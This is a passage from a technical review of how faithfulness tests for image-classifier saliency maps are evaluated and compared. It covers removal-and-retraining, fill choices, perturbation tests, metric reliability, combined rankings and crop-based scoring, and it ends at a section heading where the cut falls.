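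A saliency map explains the original classifier, but ROAR measures the accuracy of retrained ones. Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) reject retraining for this reason in *EvalAttAI*. Hooker and colleagues had anticipated the objection, and argued that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original classifier too. If it doesn't drop, the pixels were either uninformative or redundant, and testing several levels of removal should reveal redundancy as a sudden fall in accuracy once more pixels are removed. This argument supports high scores better than low ones, because a faithful map still scores badly if the original classifier ignored a redundant copy of the evidence, as in Żołna and colleagues' example.

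A further objection is the persistent bias towards blurry maps reported in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023). In an experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbations scored slightly better than the paper's own method on CIFAR-10. The researchers suspected that smoothness was the reason, so they smoothed their own maps, which then scored about as well as the other two. Smoothing uses no information from the classifier, so it cannot have added any information about what the classifier uses.

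This is probably because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. If a map removes isolated pixels, a new classifier can infer the missing values from their neighbours, but if it removes a solid patch, the content is gone. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two winning methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image.

Deletion without retraining has roughly the opposite bias, because scattered holes especially disrupt a classifier that has never seen them. That would explain why methods with grainy maps, such as Integrated Gradients, look good under deletion and poor under the other test. A realistic fill may not remove this advantage. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) ran deletion with a simple inpainting fill and still found that Integrated Gradients lowered the output by far the fastest at first, then stalled. The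 paper connects the fast initial drop with adversarial examples, which it did not find for sliding-patch occlusion.

ROAR can also be run in reverse, keeping the highest-ranked pixels and replacing the rest. Like cropping, this tests whether the kept pixels are sufficient for classification. Hooker and colleagues found that it hardly separated the methods, whose accuracies all fell in a narrow range. If a random tenth of the pixels is enough for 63.53 per cent accuracy, almost any map will keep enough for a new classifier to learn from.

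### Hiding the outline

Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar images but makes the problem of outlines worse, because the new classifier can learn to use them. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe a task with two classes, distinguished by whether the object is on the left or the right of the image. Masking the pixels that a correct map ranks highest removes the object but leaves a blank patch in its place, and the new classifier can tell the class from the patch's position. Accuracy stays high, so the correct map scores badly under ROAR.

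They express the effect in terms of mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the image after filling. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side is what a new classifier can learn about the class from the filled image. On the right, the first term is the information in the remaining pixel values, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the shape and position of the mask. The third is the part of the mask's information that the filled image hides.

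If the two classes in the left-or-right task are equally common, the class carries one bit of information. With the object removed, the remaining pixels add no information about the class, so the first term is 0. The mask reveals the class, so the second term is 1. A black patch leaves the mask fully visible, so the third term is 0 and the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, enough for perfect accuracy. A fill that blended in completely would hide the mask, making the third term 1 and the total 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits. Accuracy would then drop to 50 per cent, as it should when the object has been removed.

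If the test instead removes the least relevant pixels first, higher accuracy gives the map a better score, so leaked information raises the score. The same leak lowers the score when the test removes the most relevant pixels first, which is one way the two orders can produce contradictory rankings.

Rong and colleagues' remove-and-debias test (ROAD) makes the mask harder to detect by filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. They report that retraining then makes no significant difference to the results, so ROAD skips it and saves 99 per cent of the computation. Skipping it also answers the objection that retraining means scoring a different classifier. In their main example, the older tests ranked Integrated Gradients and two smoothed variants of it differently depending on the order in which pixels were removed, while ROAD ranked them consistently.

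Rankings can be consistent and still share a bias, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* finds that ROAD also favours blurry maps. This is plausible because filling from neighbours restores isolated pixels almost perfectly but cannot restore the middle of a large patch.

### Separating the order of removal from the fill

*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) treats the removal procedure and the fill as two separate choices. This is useful because a change in ranking may come from either.

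In Nieradzik and colleagues' averages, the order of removal affects the ranking more than the fill does. Their deletion and black insertion tests use the same fill and differ only in the order, and this difference nearly reverses the ranking.

The more recent *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) reports much steadier rankings. It scored nine methods, one of them in two versions, on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and repeated each test with black, grey and blurred fills. The classifier was ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that processes an image as a grid of patches 16 pixels wide. On deletion, the black and grey rankings differ by one swap between neighbouring methods, and the grey and blur rankings are identical. On insertion, the black and grey rankings are identical, and the blur ranking differs from them by one swap between neighbours. Even the deletion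 and insertion rankings agree well, with a rho of 0.93 under the black fill.

Most methods in this comparison compute their maps patch by patch, so they differ less in how scattered their maps are than gradient methods and class activation maps do. This removes one likely cause of disagreement. The type of classifier may also matter, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

The choice of fill changes the scores. TIS, a method that hides sets of patches and measures the effect, has a deletion score of 0.121 with a black fill and 0.173 with blur. This difference is far larger than the 0.001 gap between TIS and the method just ahead of it under the black fill. Deletion scores from papers that use different fills are therefore not comparable, even if the rankings are.

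Schinagl and colleagues also report insertion minus deletion, on which a random map scores zero on average, whatever the fill. After any number of removals, the pixels still visible under a random map are a random set, as are those visible at the matching stage of insertion, so the two areas are equal on average. Nieradzik and colleagues' random map, for example, scores 0.302 on both insertion and deletion with the black fill.

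On average deletion scores, where lower is better, the random map beats Grad-CAM by 0.302 to 0.310. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score reverses that order. Grad-CAM then scores 0.384, the gradient method 0.078, an edge detector 0.069 and the random map zero. Where the insertion and deletion rankings differ, the combined ranking mostly follows insertion, because insertion scores vary more between methods and so have more weight in the result.

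### Small perturbations instead of masks

Nieradzik and colleagues avoid using a fill. They change every colour value in the image by one step out of 255, up or down, in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. People can't see the change, but it usually lowers the class probability. They then restore the original values in the order given by the map and measure the area under the probability curve. A large area means that the map gave high ranks to the pixels whose changes had lowered the probability. The table shows how six of the 14 methods rank by average score. Grad-CAM++ and ReciproCAM are related to class activation mapping, and Blur Integrated Gradients replaces the black starting image with a blurred one.

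| Method | Deletion, black | Insertion, black | Insertion, blurred | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 5 (tied) | 7 | 12 | 1 |
| Gradient | 3 | 14 | 14 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 11 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| ReciproCAM | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Grad-CAM | 7 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 1 | 12 | 6 | 9 |

SmoothGrad and the gradient method gain the most compared with insertion, and Grad-CAM is no longer near the top. ROAR ranked SmoothGrad and the gradient method below a random ranking, so two fixes for the same problem give conflicting results for these methods.

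Nieradzik and colleagues checked their perturbation test with a random map, which should rank last, and an edge detector, which should rank second to last. The random map ranked last in all 15 combinations of classifier and image collection on the perturbation test, compared with 12 on blurred insertion, 11 on black insertion and 2 on deletion. The edge detector ranked second to last in 15, 12, 4 and 3 combinations, respectively. They also used Kendall's tau to measure how similarly each test ranks the methods across combinations. It averaged 0.47 for perturbation, 0.43 for blurred insertion, 0.35 for black insertion and 0.24 for deletion. Perturbation's lead over blurred insertion is small, given that individual values vary by about 0.25 to 0.3 around these averages.

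They also show that their test picks a cleaner-looking SmoothGrad map than deletion does, which says little about faithfulness.

There is a more basic reason to doubt the new ranking, which follows from how the perturbation works. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to pixel value i, and ε the step of 1/255. The perturbation adds ε times the sign of gᵢ, so for a very small step the error rises by about

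ε Σᵢ |gᵢ|.

Restoring value i undoes about ε|gᵢ| of the damage, so restoring the values with the largest |gᵢ| first undoes it fastest. The gradient method produces a map very close to these magnitudes, and SmoothGrad averages similar maps. The lead of these two methods is therefore unsurprising, since the test comes close to defining the gradient map as the right answer.

Nieradzik and colleagues found the same ranking with a stronger attack, but that attack also follows the gradient, so the result doesn't address the problem. They advise against gradient-free attacks because these may move the image further from natural photographs. SmoothGrad beats the plain gradient, which counts slightly in their favour because it shows that the test doesn't simply favour the gradient its attack follows.

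The perturbation test may measure a different property. It shows where the classifier is sensitive to tiny changes, while deletion and cropping show the effect of removing content. For a linear classifier, sensitivity to tiny changes is the same for every image.

Nielsen and colleagues had earlier criticised a similar test, c-Eval, which applies an adversarial perturbation only to the most important pixels. They object that such a perturbation is designed for the whole image and that its effect varies from pixel to pixel. Restoring a perturbation piece by piece, as Nieradzik and colleagues do, is open to the same criticism. Nielsen and colleagues instead add a faint copy of the saliency map to the image and measure the drop in accuracy. The gradient method did best on this test, as they expected, because the gradient is by definition the direction in which a small change has the most effect.

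### Training on the score

Schinagl and colleagues trained an attribution method, AHA, to do well on deletion and insertion, two tests meant to measure faithfulness. AHA is a neural network that produces a map in one pass. Both scores depend on sorting pixels, which gives no useful gradient because a small change to a map's values usually leaves the order unchanged. They therefore replaced the hard sort with a soft one, in which each region belongs partly to several ranks, and trained the network to minimise the deletion score minus the insertion score.

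During training, AHA ranks a grid of square regions 8 to 32 pixels wide, because a network trained on single pixels was expected to exploit weaknesses of the classifier instead of finding evidence. The grid's size and position change at random, and a penalty discourages isolated peaks. These precautions imply that a map can earn a good deletion score without being faithful.

AHA did well on the scores it was trained for, so Schinagl and colleagues also ran ROAD on the same 5,000 images to see how much of its lead depended on those scores. Of the methods in the table below, MDA searches for the best-scoring map separately for each image, while TIS and ViT-CX do not optimise for the scores. Both columns give the score for the favourable order minus the score for the unfavourable one, so higher is better.

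| Method | Insertion minus deletion | ROAD |
|---|---|---|
| AHA | 0.716 | 0.555 |
| MDA | 0.624 | 0.498 |
| TIS | 0.565 | 0.543 |
| ViT-CX | 0.486 | 0.463 |

AHA stays in first place on ROAD, which Schinagl and colleagues take as a sign that its results are not an artefact of its training. But its lead over TIS shrinks from 0.151 to 0.012, and MDA falls from 0.059 ahead of TIS to 0.045 behind. Differences between methods are generally smaller on ROAD, but not by enough to explain these changes. AHA's lead over TIS was about two thirds of the gap between the best and worst methods on the first test and about an eighth on ROAD. Much of the two optimised methods' advantage seems specific to the fills they were optimised for.

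Schinagl and colleagues also tested transfer between classifiers by explaining ViT-B/16 with maps from an AHA network trained for ViT-B/32, a related classifier with larger patches. These maps scored 0.650, compared with 0.715 for the AHA network trained for ViT-B/16 and 0.624 for MDA, which was also optimised for ViT-B/16. A map made for another classifier can therefore score higher than one made for the classifier being explained. Schinagl and colleagues suggest that accurate classifiers tend to rely on similar evidence. Another possibility is that the score mostly rewards compact maps of the object, which would look much the same for any competent classifier.

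In one demonstration, researchers retrained a classifier on images in which every photograph of sunglasses contained a small white circle. The classifier then recognised all the sunglasses photographs that had the circle. AHA, trained on the original classifier, still marked the usual features. After a few more steps of optimising deletion and insertion on the altered classifier, the map moved to the circle. Optimising these scores can therefore reveal the evidence a classifier uses even when that evidence is not the object, though the demonstration tested only one planted shortcut.

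A high deletion or insertion score is thus weaker evidence for AHA or MDA than for a method developed without using the score, just as a good crop score is weaker evidence for the 2017 masking model. Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge that their objective is limited by its dependence on the fill. Cropping would be a more independent check than ROAD, because it involves neither a fill nor an order of removal, but they report no crop scores.

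## Studies that correlate many evaluation metrics

Masking tests rank methods differently depending on the fill and the order of removal, so their agreement with cropping also depends on these choices. At least six studies have scored a range of attribution methods with several tests and measured how well the results agree. None of the six includes the crop score, although at a fixed threshold it would require only one more classification per map. Agreement between cropping and masking therefore has not been measured on this scale, and the best evidence is still Agarwal and Nguyen's comparison of eight related methods.

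The six studies do show how well masking tests agree with one another. If a masking test ranks methods unpredictably, its rankings can't closely match those from cropping either.

### Noise, different properties or a faulty test

A low correlation between two tests may mean that the scores are noisy, that the tests measure different properties, or that one test is faulty.

Noise lowers a correlation even when both tests measure the same thing. Psychologists, who also have to compare tests without an answer key, use the approximation

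observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the tests' reliabilities, meaning the correlation each would have with a repeat of itself. Two tests of the same property with reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 would correlate at only about 0.69.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) applied the concepts of reliability and validity to attribution maps. A test is reliable if its results are consistent, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it. For example, a test that always ranked the map with the smallest marked area first would be perfectly reliable but would provide no information about the classifier.

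Researchers can check reliability without knowing which map is correct. Checking validity is harder and requires a map whose rank is known in advance, such as a random one.

Studies also differ in what they correlate. In this made-up example, two tests score two methods on three images, and higher is better.

| Image | Method A, test X | Method A, test Y | Method B, test X | Method B, test Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
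| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

For either method, the two tests rank the images in opposite orders, so the rank correlation over images is −1, but both tests rank A first on every image. Only a correlation over methods shows whether two tests would rank the same method first. Tomsett and colleagues and Gevaert and colleagues correlate two tests over images, separately for each method. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues) and *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues) correlate over methods.

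### Rankings that change from image to image

Tomsett and colleagues compare a set of attribution methods to a battery of psychological tests taken by the network, with each image as a different examiner. If the examiners rank the methods alike, the scoring is reliable. The statistic for this is Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the disagreement between the images' rankings and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give about 0.

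Their experiment used a small convolutional network with 86 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. They scored an edge detector and four attribution methods: the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the pixel value, and two methods that pass the class score back through the layers (deep Taylor decomposition and DeepSHAP). One test removed pixels cumulatively, in either order. Another changed one pixel at a time and correlated the attributions with the changes in output. They ran each test with both the average colour and random colours as the fill.

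They concluded that such tests can be unreliable on individual maps and that the tests they examined did not measure the same notion of faithfulness. In an abstract of the same title, Harborne, Tomsett and colleagues (2019) add that a method's measured faithfulness varies a lot between images and depends on the image's class.

When the evidence is redundant, changing pixels one at a time and changing them cumulatively measure different properties, so it is not surprising that the results differ. The disagreement doesn't show that either test is faulty.

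Published rankings can still be reliable when alpha is low, because they average over many images. Suppose one method beats another on 55 per cent of images. The winner on any single image is nearly random, but over 2,000 images that lead is more than four standard errors above an even split. Low alpha matters most to someone who has to trust one particular map, the case that concerned Tomsett and colleagues.

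Gevaert and colleagues computed alpha for 14 tests on eight image datasets, from small greyscale digits to ImageNet, using 256 correctly classified images from each. Most tests gave their most consistent results on the small greyscale images, and insertion was among the least consistent tests on almost every dataset.

Gevaert and colleagues also isolated one source of noise, the random sampling in a test called Sensitivity-n. The test removes random sets of n pixels and correlates the drop in output with the sum of the removed attributions. It draws 100 sets, which is very few for an image with 50,176 pixels. They ran the test 100 times on the same images and compared it with a version that removes random sets of superpixels. The superpixel version had a much higher signal-to-noise ratio on the three collections of large images, and a higher alpha. Deletion with a constant fill involves no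 random sampling, so repeating it gives the same score, and its inconsistency must come from differences between the images.

In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) applied alpha to a test without masking. They arranged four photographs in a square, two of them from the class to be explained, and measured where the attribution fell. Precision is the share of the positive attribution that falls on the two photographs from that class. For methods that also give negative attributions, sensitivity is the positive share of the attribution on those two photographs, and specificity is the negative share of the attribution on the other two.

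The table gives alpha for the four methods with negative attributions, using ResNet-50. Fresz and colleagues expected nearly random scores for the two dog breeds because the breeds look very similar.

| Photographs in the mosaics | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby cats and sports cars | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Two breeds of mountain dog | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| All ImageNet classes | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.49 |

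Precision behaves as expected on the dog images, but sensitivity and specificity are almost perfectly reliable, probably because the methods differ in how much negative attribution they produce. B-cos, for example, produces hardly any, so its sensitivity is close to 1 and its specificity close to 0 wherever its attributions fall on the mosaic. The ranking of methods then stays the same from image to image, whether or not their maps point to the right photographs.

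Fresz and colleagues consider the generally higher reliability of the additional scores a benefit. The result for the dogs suggests it is not, since these scores are most reliable where there is least to measure. The researchers did not correlate the scores with one another, because the rankings visibly differed and no method did well on every score.

### How closely the tests agree

Most of the 14 tests that Gevaert and colleagues used correlated weakly with one another across images. They write that they compared 14 saliency methods, but their table lists 17. On all but the simplest images, the methods split into two groups. Class activation maps and superpixel-based methods, which produce coarse maps, did well on some tests, while several gradient-based methods, which produce fine-grained maps, did well on others. Gevaert and colleagues suggest that coarse and fine maps may need different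 tests.

Different fills, by contrast, gave similar scores. The table shows correlations over ImageNet images for removing, or inserting, the most relevant pixels first.

| Fills compared | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour and blur | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Average colour and random | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Blur and random | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Gevaert and colleagues conclude that versions of one test are largely redundant and advise choosing a single suitable fill. Stassin and colleagues conclude the opposite and advise reporting results for several fills.

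Stassin and colleagues averaged each method's scores on each test over 2,000 images, then used Kendall's tau to correlate the tests across methods. They used nine attribution methods, among them Grad-CAM, RISE, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, and three dummy maps that don't depend on the classifier. Six of their 14 tests measure faithfulness. The others measure how stable a map is under small changes to the image, how concise it is, or how much it changes when the network's parameters or the class being explained change. The classifiers were ResNet-50 and VGG-16 on ImageNet, and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.

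No two faithfulness tests correlated significantly on all three combinations of classifier and image collection. The two tests in the closest pair both correlate attributions with drops in the class probability, one for single features and the other for sets of features. The tau between them was 0.82 for ResNet-50 and 0.73 for VGG-16 on ImageNet. The pixel-deletion and patch-deletion tests correlated significantly on CIFAR-10, with a tau of 0.79.

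These low correlations aren't simply a result of comparing few maps. Two measures of conciseness had a tau of 0.97, 1.0 and 0.94 on the three combinations, and two measures of stability had 0.91, 1.0 and 0.88. The experiment can therefore detect agreement where it exists. (A tau of 0.97 is one reversed pair in 66, the number of pairs among 12 maps, so the correlations must include the dummies.)

Changing the fill between black, white and two kinds of random colour changed the rankings considerably. When single pixels were deleted, tau between the rankings from two fills was sometimes below 0.2. The rankings were much more stable when patches were deleted, with tau above 0.85 for every pair of fills. This fits the view that scattered holes disturb a classifier by adding texture, since the texture depends on the colour of the holes.

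The two studies' findings on fills are compatible because their statistics measure different things. An image with a very high class score tends to keep a high score during deletion, whether the holes are grey or blurred. This raises correlations computed across images, but it doesn't show that two fills rank the methods alike. Gevaert and colleagues also cap deletion at 15 per cent, which limits how much the fill can affect the score. Stassin and colleagues' result is the relevant one for choosing a method.

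The same caution applies to another conclusion by Gevaert and colleagues. They found strong negative correlations between removing the most relevant pixels first and removing the least relevant first, and suggest that running one of the two tests is enough. But if the class score stays high as pixels are removed, the map does badly on the first test and well on the second. If both tests are scored so that higher is better, this alone could make their scores negatively correlated across images.

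Vandersmissen and Oramas (2023) report scores that can be ranked directly in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*. They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs from 100 classes and replaced pixels with the average colour. Their results for ResNet-50 follow, including those for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), another method that passes the class score back through the layers.

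| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.499 | 0.132 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 | 0.165 |
| LRP | 0.440 | 0.076 |
| Sliding patch | 0.255 | 0.107 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.237 | 0.062 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.168 | 0.104 |

RISE and Grad-CAM are the two best methods on insertion and the two worst on deletion. Spearman's rho between the two columns is −0.66, similar to the −0.42 in Nieradzik and colleagues' averages over 14 methods. With six methods, two unrelated tests would give a rho of −0.66 or lower about 9 per cent of the time, so the table alone is weak evidence of a negative correlation, but the pattern recurs across studies.

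Vandersmissen and Oramas suspect that the cause is sparsity, meaning how few pixels carry most of a map's attribution. They also used the average drop test, which multiplies the image by the map and measures the loss in the class score. The score fell by 15 per cent for Grad-CAM and 97 per cent for Integrated Gradients. Multiplying an image by a map that is almost zero everywhere leaves very little of the image, even if the few bright pixels are the right ones. The test therefore responds to a map's sparsity as well as its faithfulness, which is closer to a fault than to a legitimate difference in what the tests measure.

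### The same test on another classifier

Duan and colleagues ran deletion in both orders of removal on eight methods, all of which use gradients or pass the output back through the network. Their 26 test cases paired six convolutional classifiers with ImageNet, Places365, food photographs and aerial images, though not every classifier was tested on every collection. They ranked the methods in each case and called a Spearman correlation strong above 0.8, moderate from 0.6 to 0.8 and weak below 0.6.

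| What differs between the two rankings | Strong correlations |
|---|---|
| Classifier | 2 of 18 |
| Image collection | 5 of 18 |
| Order of removal | 0 of 9 |

On this scale, Agarwal and Nguyen's correlation between cropping and deletion was moderate on ImageNet (0.67) and weak on Places365 (0.48). Disagreement this large also occurs without cropping. In most of Duan and colleagues' comparisons, deletion results for different classifiers agreed at most "moderately", even though nothing else changed.

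Gevaert and colleagues also found that results depend on the image collection. They compared DeepSHAP with DeepLIFT, the method it builds on, which requires less computation. DeepSHAP did better on 60 to 80 per cent of ImageNet images by most tests, but DeepLIFT did better on a majority of handwritten digit images by almost every test.

Noise is probably not the main reason for these changes. Duan and colleagues saved a ResNet-18 at four points during a training run on aerial images and ranked the methods at each one. The rankings hardly changed between epochs 100 and 200, which shows that small changes to the parameters don't substantially reorder the methods. Because all the checkpoints came from one run, the result does not show how much the ranking would vary between separately trained copies of the network.

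The remaining explanations are that a method produces more faithful maps for some classifiers than for others, or that the classifiers react differently to masked images. Duan and colleagues' design can't distinguish these, because either could produce a stable ranking across checkpoints. LRP did much worse on Inception-v4 than on ResNet-18 or VGG-19 when the most relevant ImageNet pixels were masked first, and there is some independent evidence that its maps change with the classifier. Vandersmissen and Oramas, using other classifiers, found that several LRP maps for ResNet-50 had strong noise around the image's edges, which was absent for VGG16. This difference is visible in the maps themselves, so it doesn't depend on how the classifiers react to masking.

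Duan and colleagues also tried ROAD, which fills missing pixels from their neighbours, on ResNet-18 with aerial images and Inception-v4 with food images, each in both orders of removal. None of the six correlations between these four setups passed 0.8, the threshold for a strong correlation. Four of the six comparisons change both the classifier and the images, and ROAD's designers made no claim about such comparisons. The other two change only the order of removal, where ROAD is supposed to help.

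### Maps that should come last

Correlations can show that tests disagree, but not which test is wrong. Stassin and colleagues therefore included three dummy maps: random values, an edge detector's output, and a smooth bump in the centre of the image. None of these depends on the classifier, so they expected a faithfulness test to rank all three near the bottom.

No faithfulness test did so consistently. With ResNet-50, the pixel-deletion and patch-deletion tests both ranked the random map highly. Another test, which adds features in order of increasing attribution and checks how often the class probability rises, ranked the central bump best on one image dataset and worst on the other.

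The random map's good rank is hard to explain except as a fault in deletion. Patch deletion had the same fault even though its rankings were the steadiest across fills, which again shows that a metric can be consistent without being valid.

The bump is a less convincing control because, although it ignores the classifier, it often covers pixels that the classifier uses, as the centre box does in the crop tests. A test that ranked the bump in the middle might be correctly measuring how much those pixels matter to the classifier, but the bump's score would still be poor evidence about the procedure that made the map.

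Dummy maps also exposed weaknesses in tests of other properties. One stability test ranked the edge detector among the best methods, although small changes to an image can create new edges. Tests that randomise the network or change the requested class tended to give the random map good scores, because it changes every time regardless of the network.

These controls separate a faulty test from a noisy one better than a correlation can, but two tests that pass them may still measure different properties. For example, insertion and cropping might both rank a random map last but rank Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad differently, without either test being faulty.

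### One combined ranking or a test for each use

Since rankings vary, Duan and colleagues propose combining them. Their score, Meta-Rank, starts from the share P of test cases in which one method beats another and converts it into log-odds:

κ₁ − κ₂ = log(P / (1 − P)).

Here κ₁ and κ₂ are the two methods' final scores. A method that beats another in 20 of the 26 cases should score log(20/6), or 1.20, higher. Every pair of methods gives one such equation, and together they determine the scores. (If a method wins all 26 cases, the odds are infinite and the formula needs some correction.)

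The gradient multiplied by the input ranks first with 2.32, followed by Integrated Gradients with 2.07 and DeepLIFT with 1.08. The lead of 0.25 corresponds to beating Integrated Gradients in about 56 per cent of cases, or 14 to 15 of the 26. Deconvnet is last with −3.97.

The argument for combining results is that researchers then cannot make a method look good by choosing a favourable classifier or image collection. Duan and colleagues surveyed earlier papers and found that these choices varied widely. They also expect masking artefacts to partly cancel out as the test cases become more diverse.

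That expectation holds only for errors that differ between cases. All 26 cases use deletion, so a bias of deletion itself would remain in the average. The leaders in fact have something in common with the test. If deletion sets a pixel value xᵢ to zero, then the class score f falls by approximately

xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

The top-ranked method uses this product as its attribution. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT also usually measure contributions relative to a zero image. If Duan and colleagues removed pixels by setting them to zero, as is common, these three methods may have ranked highest partly because they share that reference point. The researchers themselves attribute the top method's success to the stability of its attributions under perturbation.

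The result also depends on which cases are averaged. Ten of the 26 use aerial photographs, and none uses a vision transformer. If the faithfulness of a method really varies from one classifier to another, the average may not apply to a particular user's classifier.

Gevaert and colleagues instead recommend testing on the user's own classifier and images. The user first chooses a baseline, such as a random map, and then selects tests, either by judgement or by using a pilot study to remove redundant and inconsistent ones. Next, the user discards methods whose maps barely change when the network's parameters are randomised, and compares the rest on the selected tests. Fresz and colleagues agree that the classifier, the images and the method need to be evaluated together. Stassin and colleagues leave users to decide which properties matter to them.

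This approach suits someone who has to explain one system, but it depends heavily on choosing the tests well. A researcher could pick the test that favours a preferred method. Selecting tests by reliability does not prevent mistakes either, because Fresz and colleagues' sensitivity score would have passed such a pilot on the mountain dogs with an alpha of 0.98. Gevaert and colleagues call their guidelines exploratory and concede that contradictory tests make it hard to prove one method better than another.

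Combining rankings is most defensible when they measure the same property, as with deletion on several classifiers. It is less suitable for cropping and deletion, which measure different properties. A method ranked first by cropping and eighth by deletion would have the same average rank as one ranked fourth and fifth, although the two would be useful for different purposes. The crop score deserves more weight when the goal is to find a small region that supports the classification on its own. Deletion is better suited to finding all the evidence that must be removed before the classifier changes its prediction, provided a check first shows that deletion ranks a random map near the bottom on that classifier.

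## What cropping and enlarging do to a classifier

Cropping needs no fill, so it avoids the patches and blurred holes that can change the rankings in a masking test. But cropping and enlarging make the marked object bigger, sometimes stretch it, move it towards the middle of the frame and remove some of its surroundings. Each of these changes can raise or lower the class probability, whether or not the saliency map used to choose the crop is faithful.

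The combined effect can be large. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) gave classifiers 324 differently zoomed versions of each ImageNet photograph. ResNet-50 labels 75.75 per cent of the photographs correctly under standard framing, and 96.78 per cent correctly in at least one of the 324 versions. Changing the framing can therefore correct ResNet-50's label for about a fifth of the photographs, without any attribution map.

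### Why crops resemble training images

Most ImageNet classifiers are trained on crops. In the usual procedure, called random resized cropping, the training program picks a random rectangle from a photograph, resizes it to a square and keeps the photograph's label. The rectangle covers between 8 and 100 per cent of the photograph, according to *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020). All areas in that range are equally likely, so nearly a fifth of training crops cover a quarter of the photograph or less.

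This training procedure produces nothing like an image with grey or blurred holes. So for a classifier trained this way, the probability on a crop is easier to interpret than the probability on a half-deleted image, which is the best argument for the crop-and-resize test.

The argument has limits, because evaluation crops can be smaller or more distorted than those used in training. In ordinary testing, a classifier receives about the central 77 per cent of a photograph. A crop of a tenth of that input covers 7.7 per cent of the photograph, just below the smallest training crop, and the crop score rewards smaller crops down to 5 per cent of the input. PyTorch, a widely used software library, by default limits training crops to shapes between 3:4 and 4:3. A crop 60 pixels wide and 180 high, stretched to a square as in Dabkowski and Gal's test, is distorted more than twice as much as any of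 these.

Training on crops also teaches a classifier to name the class from whatever the crop contains. Suppose a classifier relies on a dog's face in the whole photograph, and its output barely changes if someone hides the paws. If its training included many crops of paws, it may still give "dog" a high probability on a crop of one paw. A saliency map that marks the paw would get a good crop score, although the paw hardly affected the original decision. The crop score measures how well the classifier can name the class from a region alone, which can differ from how much that region contributed to its output on the whole image.

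### Size, detail and proportions

Random resized cropping has a side effect that Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, worked out. Small training crops undergo more enlargement than the standard test crop, so objects look bigger in training than in testing. If σ is the side of a training crop as a fraction of the side of a square photograph, the ratio of an object's size in testing to its size in training is

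r_test / r_train ≈ 1.15σ.

The factor 1.15 comes from standard test framing, which trims the edges and so enlarges objects slightly. Since the crop's area σ² is uniform between 0.08 and 1, σ averages about 0.71, and the ratio of test size to training size averages about 0.80. At the smallest σ, 0.28, an object in testing is a third of its training size.

Enlarging objects at test time should therefore improve accuracy up to a point. Touvron and colleagues found this when they enlarged the test images for a ResNet-50 trained on images 224 pixels wide. Its accuracy rose from 77.0 per cent at 224 pixels to 78.4 at 288, then fell to 76.6 at 448. The best size without retraining was 1.29 times the original, close to the 1.25 that would cancel the average mismatch.

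A crop that enlarges objects by a factor of 1.25 covers 64 per cent of the image. A box of about that size might therefore improve recognition somewhat even if it is placed without a saliency map, provided it does not cut off the object. This may be why GoogLeNet recognised objects slightly better in the 2017 centre boxes, which covered half the image, than in whole images.

The comparison with crops isn't exact, because a larger input also carries more detail and changes the statistics of the network's activations. A crop resized to 224 pixels need not change those statistics. After Touvron and colleagues retrained the last layers to correct for them, the best input size rose to 384 pixels, with an accuracy of 79.0 per cent. So too much enlargement harms recognition partly for reasons specific to larger inputs.

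A crop from the original image file can give the classifier detail that it lacked when it made the decision under study. For example, when a square photograph 1,000 pixels wide is shrunk to a 224-pixel input, a region 250 pixels wide becomes 56 pixels wide. Cropping that region from the input and enlarging it to 224 pixels adds no detail, whereas cropping it from the original file keeps nearly all of its 250-pixel width. A test of faithfulness should therefore crop the classifier's own input, even though a crop from the original file is sharper.

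The effect of stretching is harder to estimate. Training includes mild stretching, and none of these experiments isolates its effect. Taesiri and colleagues kept the original proportions in all their zooms, so their results avoid the problem but provide no evidence about the narrow or flat boxes that some maps produce.

### What zooming alone can do

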